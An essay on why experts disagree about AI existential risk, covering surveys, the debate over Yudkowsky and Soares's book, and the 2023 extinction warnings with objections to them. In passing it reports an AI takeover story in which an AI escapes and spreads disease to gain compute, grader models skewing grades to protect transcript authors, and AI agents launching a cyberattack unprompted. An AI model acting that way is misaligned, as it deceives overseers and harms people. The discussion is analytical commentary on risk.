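Alignment researchers sometimes suspect that their critics have never read the case for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 people, most of them academics in machine learning. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

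Field found two clusters of beliefs. People with what he calls the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off if it behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

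Field's clusters describe tendencies more than camps. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements, although Field puts them in opposite clusters. The clusters group answers that tend to go together, and they would look much the same if researchers were spread along a single scale with most of them in the middle.

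He then compared beliefs with knowledge. Of the experts, 21 percent said that they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. His abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term. The actual share was well above that, though Field doesn't say how large it was.

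Respondents may also have met the idea without knowing the term. Just over half agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, although they are a standard topic in machine-learning courses.

People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. In his conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, and he suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

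His data can't show this. A person might be unconcerned because she hasn't read about alignment, or she might not have read about it because the danger never seemed plausible to her. Someone who does find it plausible will probably read more and pick up the vocabulary. Each of these would produce the same correlation.

The sample also includes about ten AI safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship in Cambridge. Their averages on the nine statements are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They know the terms from their job, and they probably took the job because they were worried. If they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, they alone could produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among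 the others. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to find out whether reading makes people more concerned. He gave each participant one of four short texts at random: a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, part of a vivid essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner about the near future, or an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

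Readers became very slightly more concerned on average, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the texts had similar effects. Russell's passage got the best reception. Some readers were scathing about their text, and one complained that it contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It rules out the idea that a few minutes with a good essay will convert most sceptics, but the texts may still have had a small effect.

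### The audience at Harvard

An event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to be a counterexample. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then asked him questions and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

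The audience's median estimate of the risk rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, and the mean rose by about six points. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

The people who changed their estimates were mostly new to the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate afterwards, and none lowered it. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22 percent raised their estimate and 3 percent lowered it. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but a group of ten is too small to show much.

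This fits the institute's experience better than it first appears. Its participants had already spent months on the arguments in the tournament, or worked on AI risk for a living, so they resembled the Harvard experts more than they did the newcomers. Arguments may well change minds mainly the first time people hear them. Afterwards, people have an opinion and replies to the other side's likely arguments.

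Soares co-wrote the study and was also the main speaker, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience also answered straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

The Harvard results don't support Field's idea that knowledge brings concern, either. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as newcomers. After it, the newcomers' average estimate had risen above theirs. But this audience was unusually worried from the start, so the pattern may not hold among machine-learning researchers.

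### Engineering and philosophy

Researchers also differ in what they count as evidence. Field quotes Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, who distinguishes an "engineering" approach to AI safety from a "philosophy" approach. Researchers taking the engineering approach start from current or past systems and look for problems that are already serious, or are small but likely to grow. Those taking the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible with today's models and to reason about abstractions without knowing many of the details.

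In these terms, Yudkowsky's argument that a powerful AI would resist shutdown is philosophy, and Chen and colleagues' test of automated alignment researchers is engineering. A strict engineer can dismiss the argument as worthless because it seems to invent a problem, while a strict philosopher can dismiss the test because the systems it measures seem too weak to have the problem that matters.

The sceptics in the institute's project reasoned much like Steinhardt's engineers, although most were professional generalists who didn't build AI. Theory didn't persuade them, but they said they would respond to demonstrations. This suggests the divide has as much to do with habits of thought as with training in computer science.

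A person's habits of thought also affect whose writing they will read. In interviews with around 100 AI experts in 2022, Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their views. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by and for their peers over philosophical material. Much of the best-known pessimistic writing is by people who don't publish in machine learning. A researcher who ignores it may be dismissing the writers without having judged their arguments.

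### Careers, employers and colleagues

People who go into AI safety because they are worried then work with colleagues who share the worry. The tournament gives some idea of how much this group overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the institute's report quoted in the comments. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might also make them more receptive to arguments for catastrophe. Nobody has tested this, though a personality questionnaire would be a simple way to start.

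Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe how this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize contests. They argue that the community mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand its culture to judge its claims. They are right that such a community can make a belief seem better supported than it is, since each member hears it from many people who all learned it in the same place. But its members also pay for criticism of their own views, as Open Philanthropy did with its prize for Pope's essay on evolution.

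Critics of each side often point to who pays it. People who own shares in an AI company have a reason to believe that its products are safe. The company may also gain from talk of how frighteningly powerful those products are, because it makes them sound impressive to investors. Non-profits that warn about AI raise money by citing the danger, and anyone well known for an opinion has a reputation to protect.

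There is very little direct evidence of how much this matters. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. Among those in universities, 82 percent thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 percent of those in industry. The question wasn't about catastrophe, and the gap could exist because working for a company makes people more comfortable with its power, or because people who dislike that power stay in universities.

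In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, and less likely to say that safety work wastes time. But fewer than twenty people from industry took part, so neither difference means much. In interviews that Field and two colleagues conducted, company researchers were less sceptical about explosive growth than academics were. Employers' interests probably influence opinion, but they don't seem to push it in one direction. We also can't judge whether an opinion is correct from the interests behind it.

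Researchers are often wrong about what their colleagues think, so someone who tries to allow for all these biases by deferring to the field as a whole may misjudge what the field believes. In the spring of 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many others they thought would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent would agree, but only 17 percent did.

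This was the largest error in the survey. A researcher who doubted that scaling up would be enough could easily have thought that half the field disagreed with her, when five in six agreed. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of large models didn't reflect what most researchers thought. They warn that such mistakes lead people to avoid subjects they think important, or to spend effort defending views that are already common. The 17 percent figure may be out of date, because later progress could have changed many researchers' opinions about scaling.

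The respondents were much better at guessing each other's views on AGI. About 58 percent thought that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and the respondents' guesses at this figure were fairly accurate. They knew that they disagreed, so neither side could easily assume that everybody shared its view.

Both results call for some caution. Only about 5 percent of the people who qualified for the survey by Michael and colleagues responded, and more than a third of those respondents had found it through Twitter. In the institute's tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. They may have had better judgement generally, or moderate people may just find it easier to guess what a mostly moderate group will say. In the survey, the 5 percent who were completely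 confident in their guesses about their colleagues made the largest errors on average.

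## How alignment researchers received the statements of Yudkowsky and MIRI

Some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's harshest critics also believe that AI could kill everyone. They have argued with him about how certain anyone can be of that, what governments should do about it, and whether the way he says it drives away people who might help.

Four of Yudkowsky's statements caused most of the argument. Two were posts on LessWrong in 2022, written for people who already knew the subject. The others were an article in TIME in 2023 and a book with Nate Soares in 2025, both for the general public.

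### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He began by calling it obvious that humanity won't solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard", as Kraus recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish summarized the post as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; the right response is to increase the log odds of survival as much as possible; and the way to do that is to think of the work as dying with dignity.

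The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log odds, so raising humanity's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent. Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely can therefore still see her work as a real gain. A plan with a better chance of success always has better log odds, so the measure mainly changes how the work feels and doesn't change which plan is best.

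Ladish, who now runs Palisade Research, objected on these grounds. He accepted the first two claims, including Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, for the sake of argument. But he rejected the advice to die with dignity, because he found the idea depressing and didn't expect it to help him do good work. He preferred to look for "outs", a term from card games for the cards that could still win a losing game.

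Others found the post more distressing. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, readers couldn't be sure how much of it was a joke. Yudkowsky and Soares later endorsed an explanation that only the title and one answer near the end were jokes. Yudkowsky had made much the same points as the post, in similar words, the previous November. Another reader complained that the communities MIRI depended on could no longer tell whether MIRI was announcing a policy or Yudkowsky was describing his own state of mind.

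### "AGI Ruin"

Two months later Yudkowsky published the reasons for his pessimism in *AGI Ruin*. He says in the preamble that he had tried several times to write a well-organised account and failed, so he was posting "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead. He thought this "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing.

Yudkowsky wrote the "AGI Ruin" list for people who already knew the basics, and he made no appeal to governments or the public. When he called alignment "lethally difficult", he meant that it was hard to build a powerful AI that doesn't kill everyone, and he wasn't asking for perfection. The post was long and loosely ordered, so a reader published *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, which rearranged its points to make them easier to find.

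Researchers mostly answered the list on its technical merits, as Christiano and Turner did, probably because a critic can accept some numbered claims and reject others. "Death with Dignity" presented an overall verdict and an attitude to adopt, and readers argued more about the attitude.

### The TIME article

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and he hadn't signed it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also said countries should track the sale of AI chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

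Yudkowsky was already an outlier among people who worried about AI. Two weeks earlier, Scott Alexander had collected estimates of the risk in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. Scott Aaronson's was 2 percent, the philosopher Will MacAskill's 3, Christiano's 10 to 20, and the forecaster Eli Lifland's 35. Alexander put the average among people working on alignment at about 30 percent, and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 90. He noted that others were also above 50 percent, but he had trouble thinking of any who were well known and had given a number.

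MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, thinks Yudkowsky's TIME article did some harm. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, he describes trying to persuade someone to fund AI safety. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on the field. But they assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they thought would never happen, and they were annoyed to hear an idea they considered so dumb. MacAskill guessed that the article was a big factor.

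A commenter replied that anyone who says stopping is a dumb idea can't be taking the danger very seriously, and that people have to try it whether or not it looks realistic. The reply is consistent if nothing else can work. The donor presumably thought other things could, and MacAskill complains that the conversation never got to them.

MIRI meanwhile made public persuasion its main work. Soares had written in 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI (2024) said in a newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Some people in effective altruism welcomed the change. One commenter on MIRI's announcement called it rational and humble, but wondered whether staff hired for technical research would be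 good at politics.

### The book and its reviewers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, literally everyone will die. Most of the argument concerns how training gives an AI goals that nobody chose. In one of their examples, developers train a chatbot called Mink to keep users talking. Once Mink becomes superintelligent, it spends eternity exchanging strange strings of text with other AIs, because these satisfy it more than conversations with people.

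Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty banning further progress towards superintelligence. Nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and research into training AI more efficiently would also be illegal. The signatories would enforce the treaty with military strikes if necessary, even against a country that threatened nuclear war. The ban would last for decades, and people might use that time to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced humans work on alignment. At the very least, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to build the capacity to stop AI development later.

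Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for readers who knew little about AI, but people in the field reviewed it too, and they disagreed about nearly everything in it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recommends the book despite his doubts. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, recommends the first two parts and would skip the third. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* is the most favourable. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk and shares the worry about superintelligence, writes in *More Was Possible* that the book makes its case badly and advises people to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. MacAskill posted a short, disappointed review on Twitter.

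| Reviewer | How great is the danger? | What about the book? | What about a global halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Everyone "probably" dies if someone builds superintelligence this way | Best long explanation of the case | Would favour waiting even on a milder view, if there were a way |
| Alexander | Below 25% | Good introduction, weak story | Makes sense on the authors' assumptions; backs smaller steps himself |
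| Shlegeris | Unclear whether humanity survives | Best basic case for lay readers, thesis unproven | Prefers incremental measures |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | Worse arguments than he expected | Wants the option to slow down, rejects a ban as the only answer |
| Collier | Serious, no figure given | Less coherent than the authors' older work | Calls the chip limits draconian |

Reviewers' estimates of the danger from AI don't predict their verdicts on the book very well. Shlegeris rejects its thesis but still hopes more people will read it, because he knows of nothing half as good for explaining the basic case to newcomers. Collier thinks the details matter too much to judge the book that way, since slightly different stories about an AI takeover lead to different research and different laws.

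### How sure anyone can be

Shlegeris has some sympathy for the title if it includes the condition about current techniques. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often drop the condition, and that they need another premise to get from "everyone would die if someone did this today" to "everyone will die". That premise could be that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like this one, which Shlegeris thought was their argument when he worked with them. But they don't claim to know when it will arrive, so they have to argue that although the world may change a great deal first, none of the changes will help enough.

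By then, people may have been using powerful AI for years, and researchers may have had a lot of practice with systems that do things nobody intended. Shlegeris thinks this would give them many chances to reduce the danger. He complains that the book barely mentions this possibility, which is his main reason for disagreeing with it.

Collier describes the same gap differently. She thinks the argument needs a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, because otherwise people could learn from one generation of AI how to handle the next. She says the book discusses this jump in two sentences of the introduction and does not defend it.

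Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He points to the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world without first improving itself very far. Sable escapes from its developers and spreads a disease that causes cancer, so that people will give it more and more computing power to find cures. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately limited Sable's abilities to show that a catastrophe could happen without such an explosion.

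Alexander had made nearly the opposite complaint about the same story. Sable becomes dangerous during a single run, thanks to a fictional technique that makes it much smarter when it uses more chips. He thinks this rigs the story in the authors' favour, because he expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over several years. Bensinger answers that they modelled the run on a real one, by OpenAI's o3, and that the field regularly advances in steps this large. Harms and Alexander could both be right, since the story has no intelligence explosion but still has one AI that gets ahead of its overseers overnight.

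MIRI argues more generally that people can't fully test a system for the situation that matters. Bensinger imagines someone who gives his general only one new soldier a day and thinks this means the general can never stage a coup. Growing the army slowly doesn't help much, because a general who can't yet win may behave quite differently from one who can. Harms says work on weaker systems is useful but insufficient, whereas Collier had taken the authors to mean that it was useless.

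MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that alignment research will be insufficient, especially if AI helps with it and people gain more time. Similarly, in the comments on Harms's reply, someone who appears to be Collier says that MIRI's case may be plausible without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but that she sees no argument that it is certain.

One commenter reversed MacAskill's question, asking why anybody should be confident that the work *will* be sufficient. That is a good question for a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence, since even a modest chance of killing everyone could be reason enough to refuse. But doubt about our survival doesn't justify certainty that we will die. Bensinger's evidence has the same limitation. He notes that Christiano, who did more than anyone to popularise the idea of gradual progress, gave a sudden takeoff a 30 percent chance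 in 2018. Christiano later said he might raise this to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he then lost. These odds are a reason not to rely on gradual progress, but they are far below 95 percent.

It isn't entirely clear how confident Yudkowsky and MIRI are that AI will kill everyone. Alexander guesses that MIRI's estimate is between 95 and 99 percent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, denies that Yudkowsky's is "99.999" percent and calls that degree of confidence insane. It also argues that a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. If so, Yudkowsky and MIRI could have called for a shutdown without claiming that extinction is nearly certain, a claim most of their critics reject. Shlegeris would have fully supported a weaker thesis, that survival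 is in doubt and that companies should have to show that the risk of extinction is extremely low.

### Old arguments about new machines

Collier's other main charge is that Yudkowsky's argument has hardly changed since about 2008, although the technology has changed completely. Yudkowsky used to imagine programmers writing an AI by hand, and for years he doubted that neural networks would achieve much, which he has since admitted was a mistake. The AI systems that now worry people are neural networks, which developers train on human writing instead of designing their inner workings line by line.

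The book treats it as bad news that developers grow AI systems instead of building them, because nobody can write morals directly into a grown system. But Collier says that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected hand-written AI to develop alien values too, because its values would change as it rapidly improved itself. She asks why the book spends a chapter on how today's models are made if the danger comes from superintelligence itself. She also thinks that training on human writing could count against his view. When chatbots have flattered users into dependence, the cause was easy to understand, since flattery keeps people engaged and makes money. Developers have also largely eliminated the open hostility that Microsoft's Bing chatbot became famous for in 2023.

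She suspects that the authors use facts about present AI when these support their argument and fall back on pure theory when they don't. She counts five objections that they answer in the chapter on why an AI would kill us, such as that people might be useful to it or make good pets. All five date from 2008 or before.

Bensinger replies that modern AI did change the authors' view, by making them more worried. Yudkowsky once warned that a machine might learn nearly all of human values and miss one, such as freedom, with terrible results. The book doesn't dwell on this because he no longer expects developers to get that close. Bensinger also thinks researchers only happened to notice the problem through the comparison with evolution, and could have noticed it in today's models instead. He describes these models as a mess of conflicting drives that developers patch without understanding the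 cause.

Both accounts have some merit. An argument about intelligence in general may well still hold when the technology changes, much as an argument about why monopolies raise prices doesn't depend on what they sell. But then neither good nor bad behaviour in a neural network can be strong evidence about whether the argument is right. Collier's charge is fair wherever the authors give one more weight than the other.

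Alexander thinks some of the old arguments now seem odd. In 2005, people told Yudkowsky that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, so he worked out how one might escape through ingenious hacking. Companies then connected their AI to the internet themselves. The book still includes some of these hacking scenarios, but Alexander thinks "lol" would now be a sufficient answer to the original objection. Bensinger applies the same lesson to his critics' careful plans for supervising AI. People spent years debating how to keep an AI in a sealed box, and he expects today's plans to have as little to do with what companies actually do.

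One critic has since reconsidered his main objection. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complained that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things. When the critic reposted the review in 2026, he added that research by Anthropic suggested AIs might be starting to want things. Models that Anthropic asked to grade transcripts gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when they believed a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but 3 percent of the time when they believed a good grade would.

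### What the critics would do instead

According to Collier, mainstream AI safety organisations think the limit of eight chips can't be implemented and would wreck the world economy if it were. Harms doubts that it would wreck the economy. Eight such chips cost over $200,000 and need a data centre's power and cooling, so hardly anyone outside the industry would notice the rule. People could also keep using the AI they already have. He accepts that the world might miss out on future growth, but thinks it misleading to call that wrecking the economy.

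Alexander can easily imagine the inspections, because countries have managed arms control before. He wants to read more about how to get the major powers to agree in the first place. He compares the book's detailed plans for chip monitoring to socialists deciding what job each of them will have in the commune after the revolution.

MacAskill called the proposal extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful, since stopping the leading companies could give others time to catch up. He also thought it distracted from more practical measures. Bensinger answered that treating a proposal as hopeless can make it so, and that promoting it needn't interfere with other safety work. Another commenter asked MacAskill why his many smaller measures couldn't include "propose to the public a plan that would actually work".

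The exchange also showed how easily people in such disputes can overlook agreement. Bensinger had understood MacAskill to oppose any government monitoring of computing power and to want governments to "sit back and let it happen". MacAskill replied that he held neither view. He thought having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, and he admitted that he had worded his criticism poorly. Shlegeris was shocked by Bensinger's summary and told him that several AI models, when prompted, had also described it as unfair. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident but still thought that most people who saw the review, which had over 100,000 views on Twitter, would have misunderstood it as he had.

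By the end, MacAskill's minimum looked quite close to the least that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, which is the ability to stop AI later. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this is enough, and MacAskill disagrees with them about whether faster or slower progress is safer in the meantime. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now is good, though he says he often changes his mind. He reasons that if AI begins to automate its own research sooner, it will have fewer chips to do it with, and society will recognize the danger earlier.

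### Tone, credibility and candour

Some complaints don't depend on whether the book's arguments are sound. The headline of Transformer's *Book Review* describes the book as a potential wake-up call but "such a chore to read". Alexander wishes the book said less about military strikes. He thinks threats of force are a normal part of arms control, but that mentioning them lets hostile critics claim that Yudkowsky wants to start a nuclear war.

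Shlegeris finds Yudkowsky and Soares weak on experimental machine learning and says they sometimes come across to researchers as "blowhards". He worries that if the book makes them famous, officials may go to them for advice he considers bad. But he isn't sure this would be a loss, since that depends on whom they would replace. Harms admits that MIRI can be abrasive about other people's hopes, but adds that Yudkowsky and Soares have both praised researchers who try to understand how AI models work internally.

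Bensinger, of MIRI, complained in turn that MacAskill sounded far too calm for someone who believed that AI companies might cause an AI takeover. He wrote that if a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, you would stop your family from boarding, and if it were the last plane out of a war zone, you would at least say loudly how bad the situation was. MacAskill partly agreed, and said he was happy to call the current situation crazy.

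MIRI thinks people should say what they believe about the danger even when it is alarming. When Alexander was giving out grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than groups with more prestige, and it answered "moral clarity". MIRI calls honesty a good default, and also expects honesty to make people take seriously ideas they now consider too extreme to discuss. Alexander notes that MIRI and the moderates both conveniently believe their honest opinions are also the best publicity. Moderates think caution keeps governments and companies listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages.

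The duty to be honest applies even if the publicity fails, and the critics mostly accept that duty. MacAskill fears that people who hear that only a decades-long ban can save them will decide they are doomed and give up, as he thinks some have done over climate change, but he says this is no reason to mislead anyone. An honest author can still choose which beliefs to emphasize. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that a much smaller risk would justify stopping, so they could honestly have put either claim on the cover.

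Yudkowsky and Soares themselves worry about defeatism. On their book's website, they object to single P(doom) figures because a high one can mean either that the world can't prevent a catastrophe or that it can but won't. If most people mean the second and everyone hears the first, they write, a preventable disaster could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ladish and MacAskill had a similar fear. By this reasoning, "Death with Dignity" looks like a mistake in communication, since its opening line didn't distinguish between the two meanings.

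### Whether the warnings brought people in

Nobody seems to have measured whether these four statements brought more people into alignment research than they drove away. Collier says most people in the field probably chose it because of Yudkowsky in some way, but she gives no figures. Alexander still meets MIT students who publicly credit their adviser with bringing them into the field, but privately admit it was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky finished in 2015. Alexander once thought writing it was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time, but now thinks he was very wrong.

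Alex Turner is one such recruit. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that in 2016 a search for the best Harry Potter fan fiction led him to LessWrong. In 2018 he changed the subject of his doctorate to alignment. He came to put the chance of doom at 80 to 85 percent if anyone developed AGI, until conversations with Pope in 2022 made him doubt that alignment was so hard. He gave up much of Yudkowsky's view but stayed in the field. He still thinks AI is developing too quickly, though he did not endorse the campaign group PauseAI.

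Yudkowsky also helped bring people into the AI industry, which he now wants to shut down. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025), he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Sam Altman has credited him with an important influence on OpenAI. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may attract people who want to build it.

All of this happened before 2022, and the effect of Harry Potter fan fiction isn't much of a guide to the effect of an article that recommends airstrikes. The evidence on the later statements is even weaker. MacAskill's donor is one person, and he was only guessing about the cause. Early readers rated the book highly, averaging 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but people who chose to buy and rate it aren't a random sample. *Review of If Anyone Builds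 It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment that the book lacked the clear explanation of experts' worries that the reviewer had looked forward to. Soares's talk at Harvard worried many newcomers, but the researchers didn't ask whether anyone planned to act on it.

A survey of alignment researchers could ask what drew them to the field and when, but it would miss everyone the warnings had discouraged from joining. To count those people, someone would have to ask students or donors who had considered working on or funding AI safety and decided against it.

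## Warnings by senior scientists and laboratory staff, and the objections to them

In the spring of 2023, some of the most respected scientists in machine learning began to warn in public that AI might lead to human extinction. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio were harder for their colleagues to ignore than Yudkowsky, because he didn't publish in the field.

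Hinton left Google that year to speak openly about his worries (Kiến Thức, *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*, 2026). He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and now thought it might take only a few years. Both had changed their minds more about how much time was left than about how hard alignment is.

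In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. In May, the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not commit the companies to any specific action, which presumably made it easier to sign.

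### The objections of 2023

The day after the Statement appeared, VentureBeat published the objections of several researchers who thought such warnings misrepresented their field. Sara Hooker, who headed the research non-profit Cohere for AI, said public discussion treated existential risk as the dominant view. She said it had been a "fringe topic" earlier that month at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where the few researchers who talked about it told her they felt marginalised. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning at Oregon State University, was "baffled" by the signatories. He said most AI researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were wildly overreacting to how fluent language models had become.

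Hooker was probably right about what people discussed at the conference, but people don't always discuss what they believe. In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. Many of them may not have wanted to tell colleagues. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

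Signatures on open letters are also a poor guide to opinion in the field, because they show only the people who agreed. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that he was tempted to write a counter-letter but wouldn't, because he would rather get on with his work.

The second objection was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru compared such talk to an attack that floods a website with traffic until nobody else can use it. She and her co-authors on a paper cited in the pause letter had already responded to the letter by asking for rules on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought the press often reported existential threats as fact, and that the repetition was leading people to disregard other dangers. He granted that a person can worry about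 both. But he said that worry is unlimited while research money and attention are not, and that the people most vocal about extinction were already among the best funded. Researchers have since tested whether one concern crowds out the other.

Jernite also thought the warnings helped large companies. Some of those issuing them wanted governments to license AI developers, and he feared regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. He pointed out that OpenAI had warned of extinction but had also threatened to leave the European Union if the company was "overregulated".

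Two well-known researchers disputed the danger itself. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main deep-learning team, argued that AI would be a key part of the solution to existential risks. LeCun thought it was too early to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe when nobody had a basic design for a machine as intelligent as a dog.

Hinton was criticized despite his reputation, and in one case because of it. Meredith Whittaker, whom Google had pushed out in 2019, called his warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he hadn't really supported Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they were risking their careers at the company. Her criticism helps explain why some people who distrusted AI companies didn't welcome a famous ally, though it has no bearing on whether he was right about extinction.

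Dietterich said the greatest risk from computers was cyberattacks, which AI would make easier to design. Three years later, the event that alarmed people most was a cyberattack, but AI agents had carried it out on their own initiative, which was not quite what he had predicted.

### AI as a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest academic alternative to the warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who want governments to ignore P(doom) figures, argue that AI will change the world over decades, through ordinary institutions, and that people can stay in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Their position has since gained enough followers that Texas Public Radio has listed them as a separate faction, which rejects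 both utopian and dystopian accounts of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case by separating three things that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Laboratories invent new methods, developers turn those methods into products, and organisations change how they work to use those products. The first can happen in months, but the others are slow. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people adopt new tools even more slowly.

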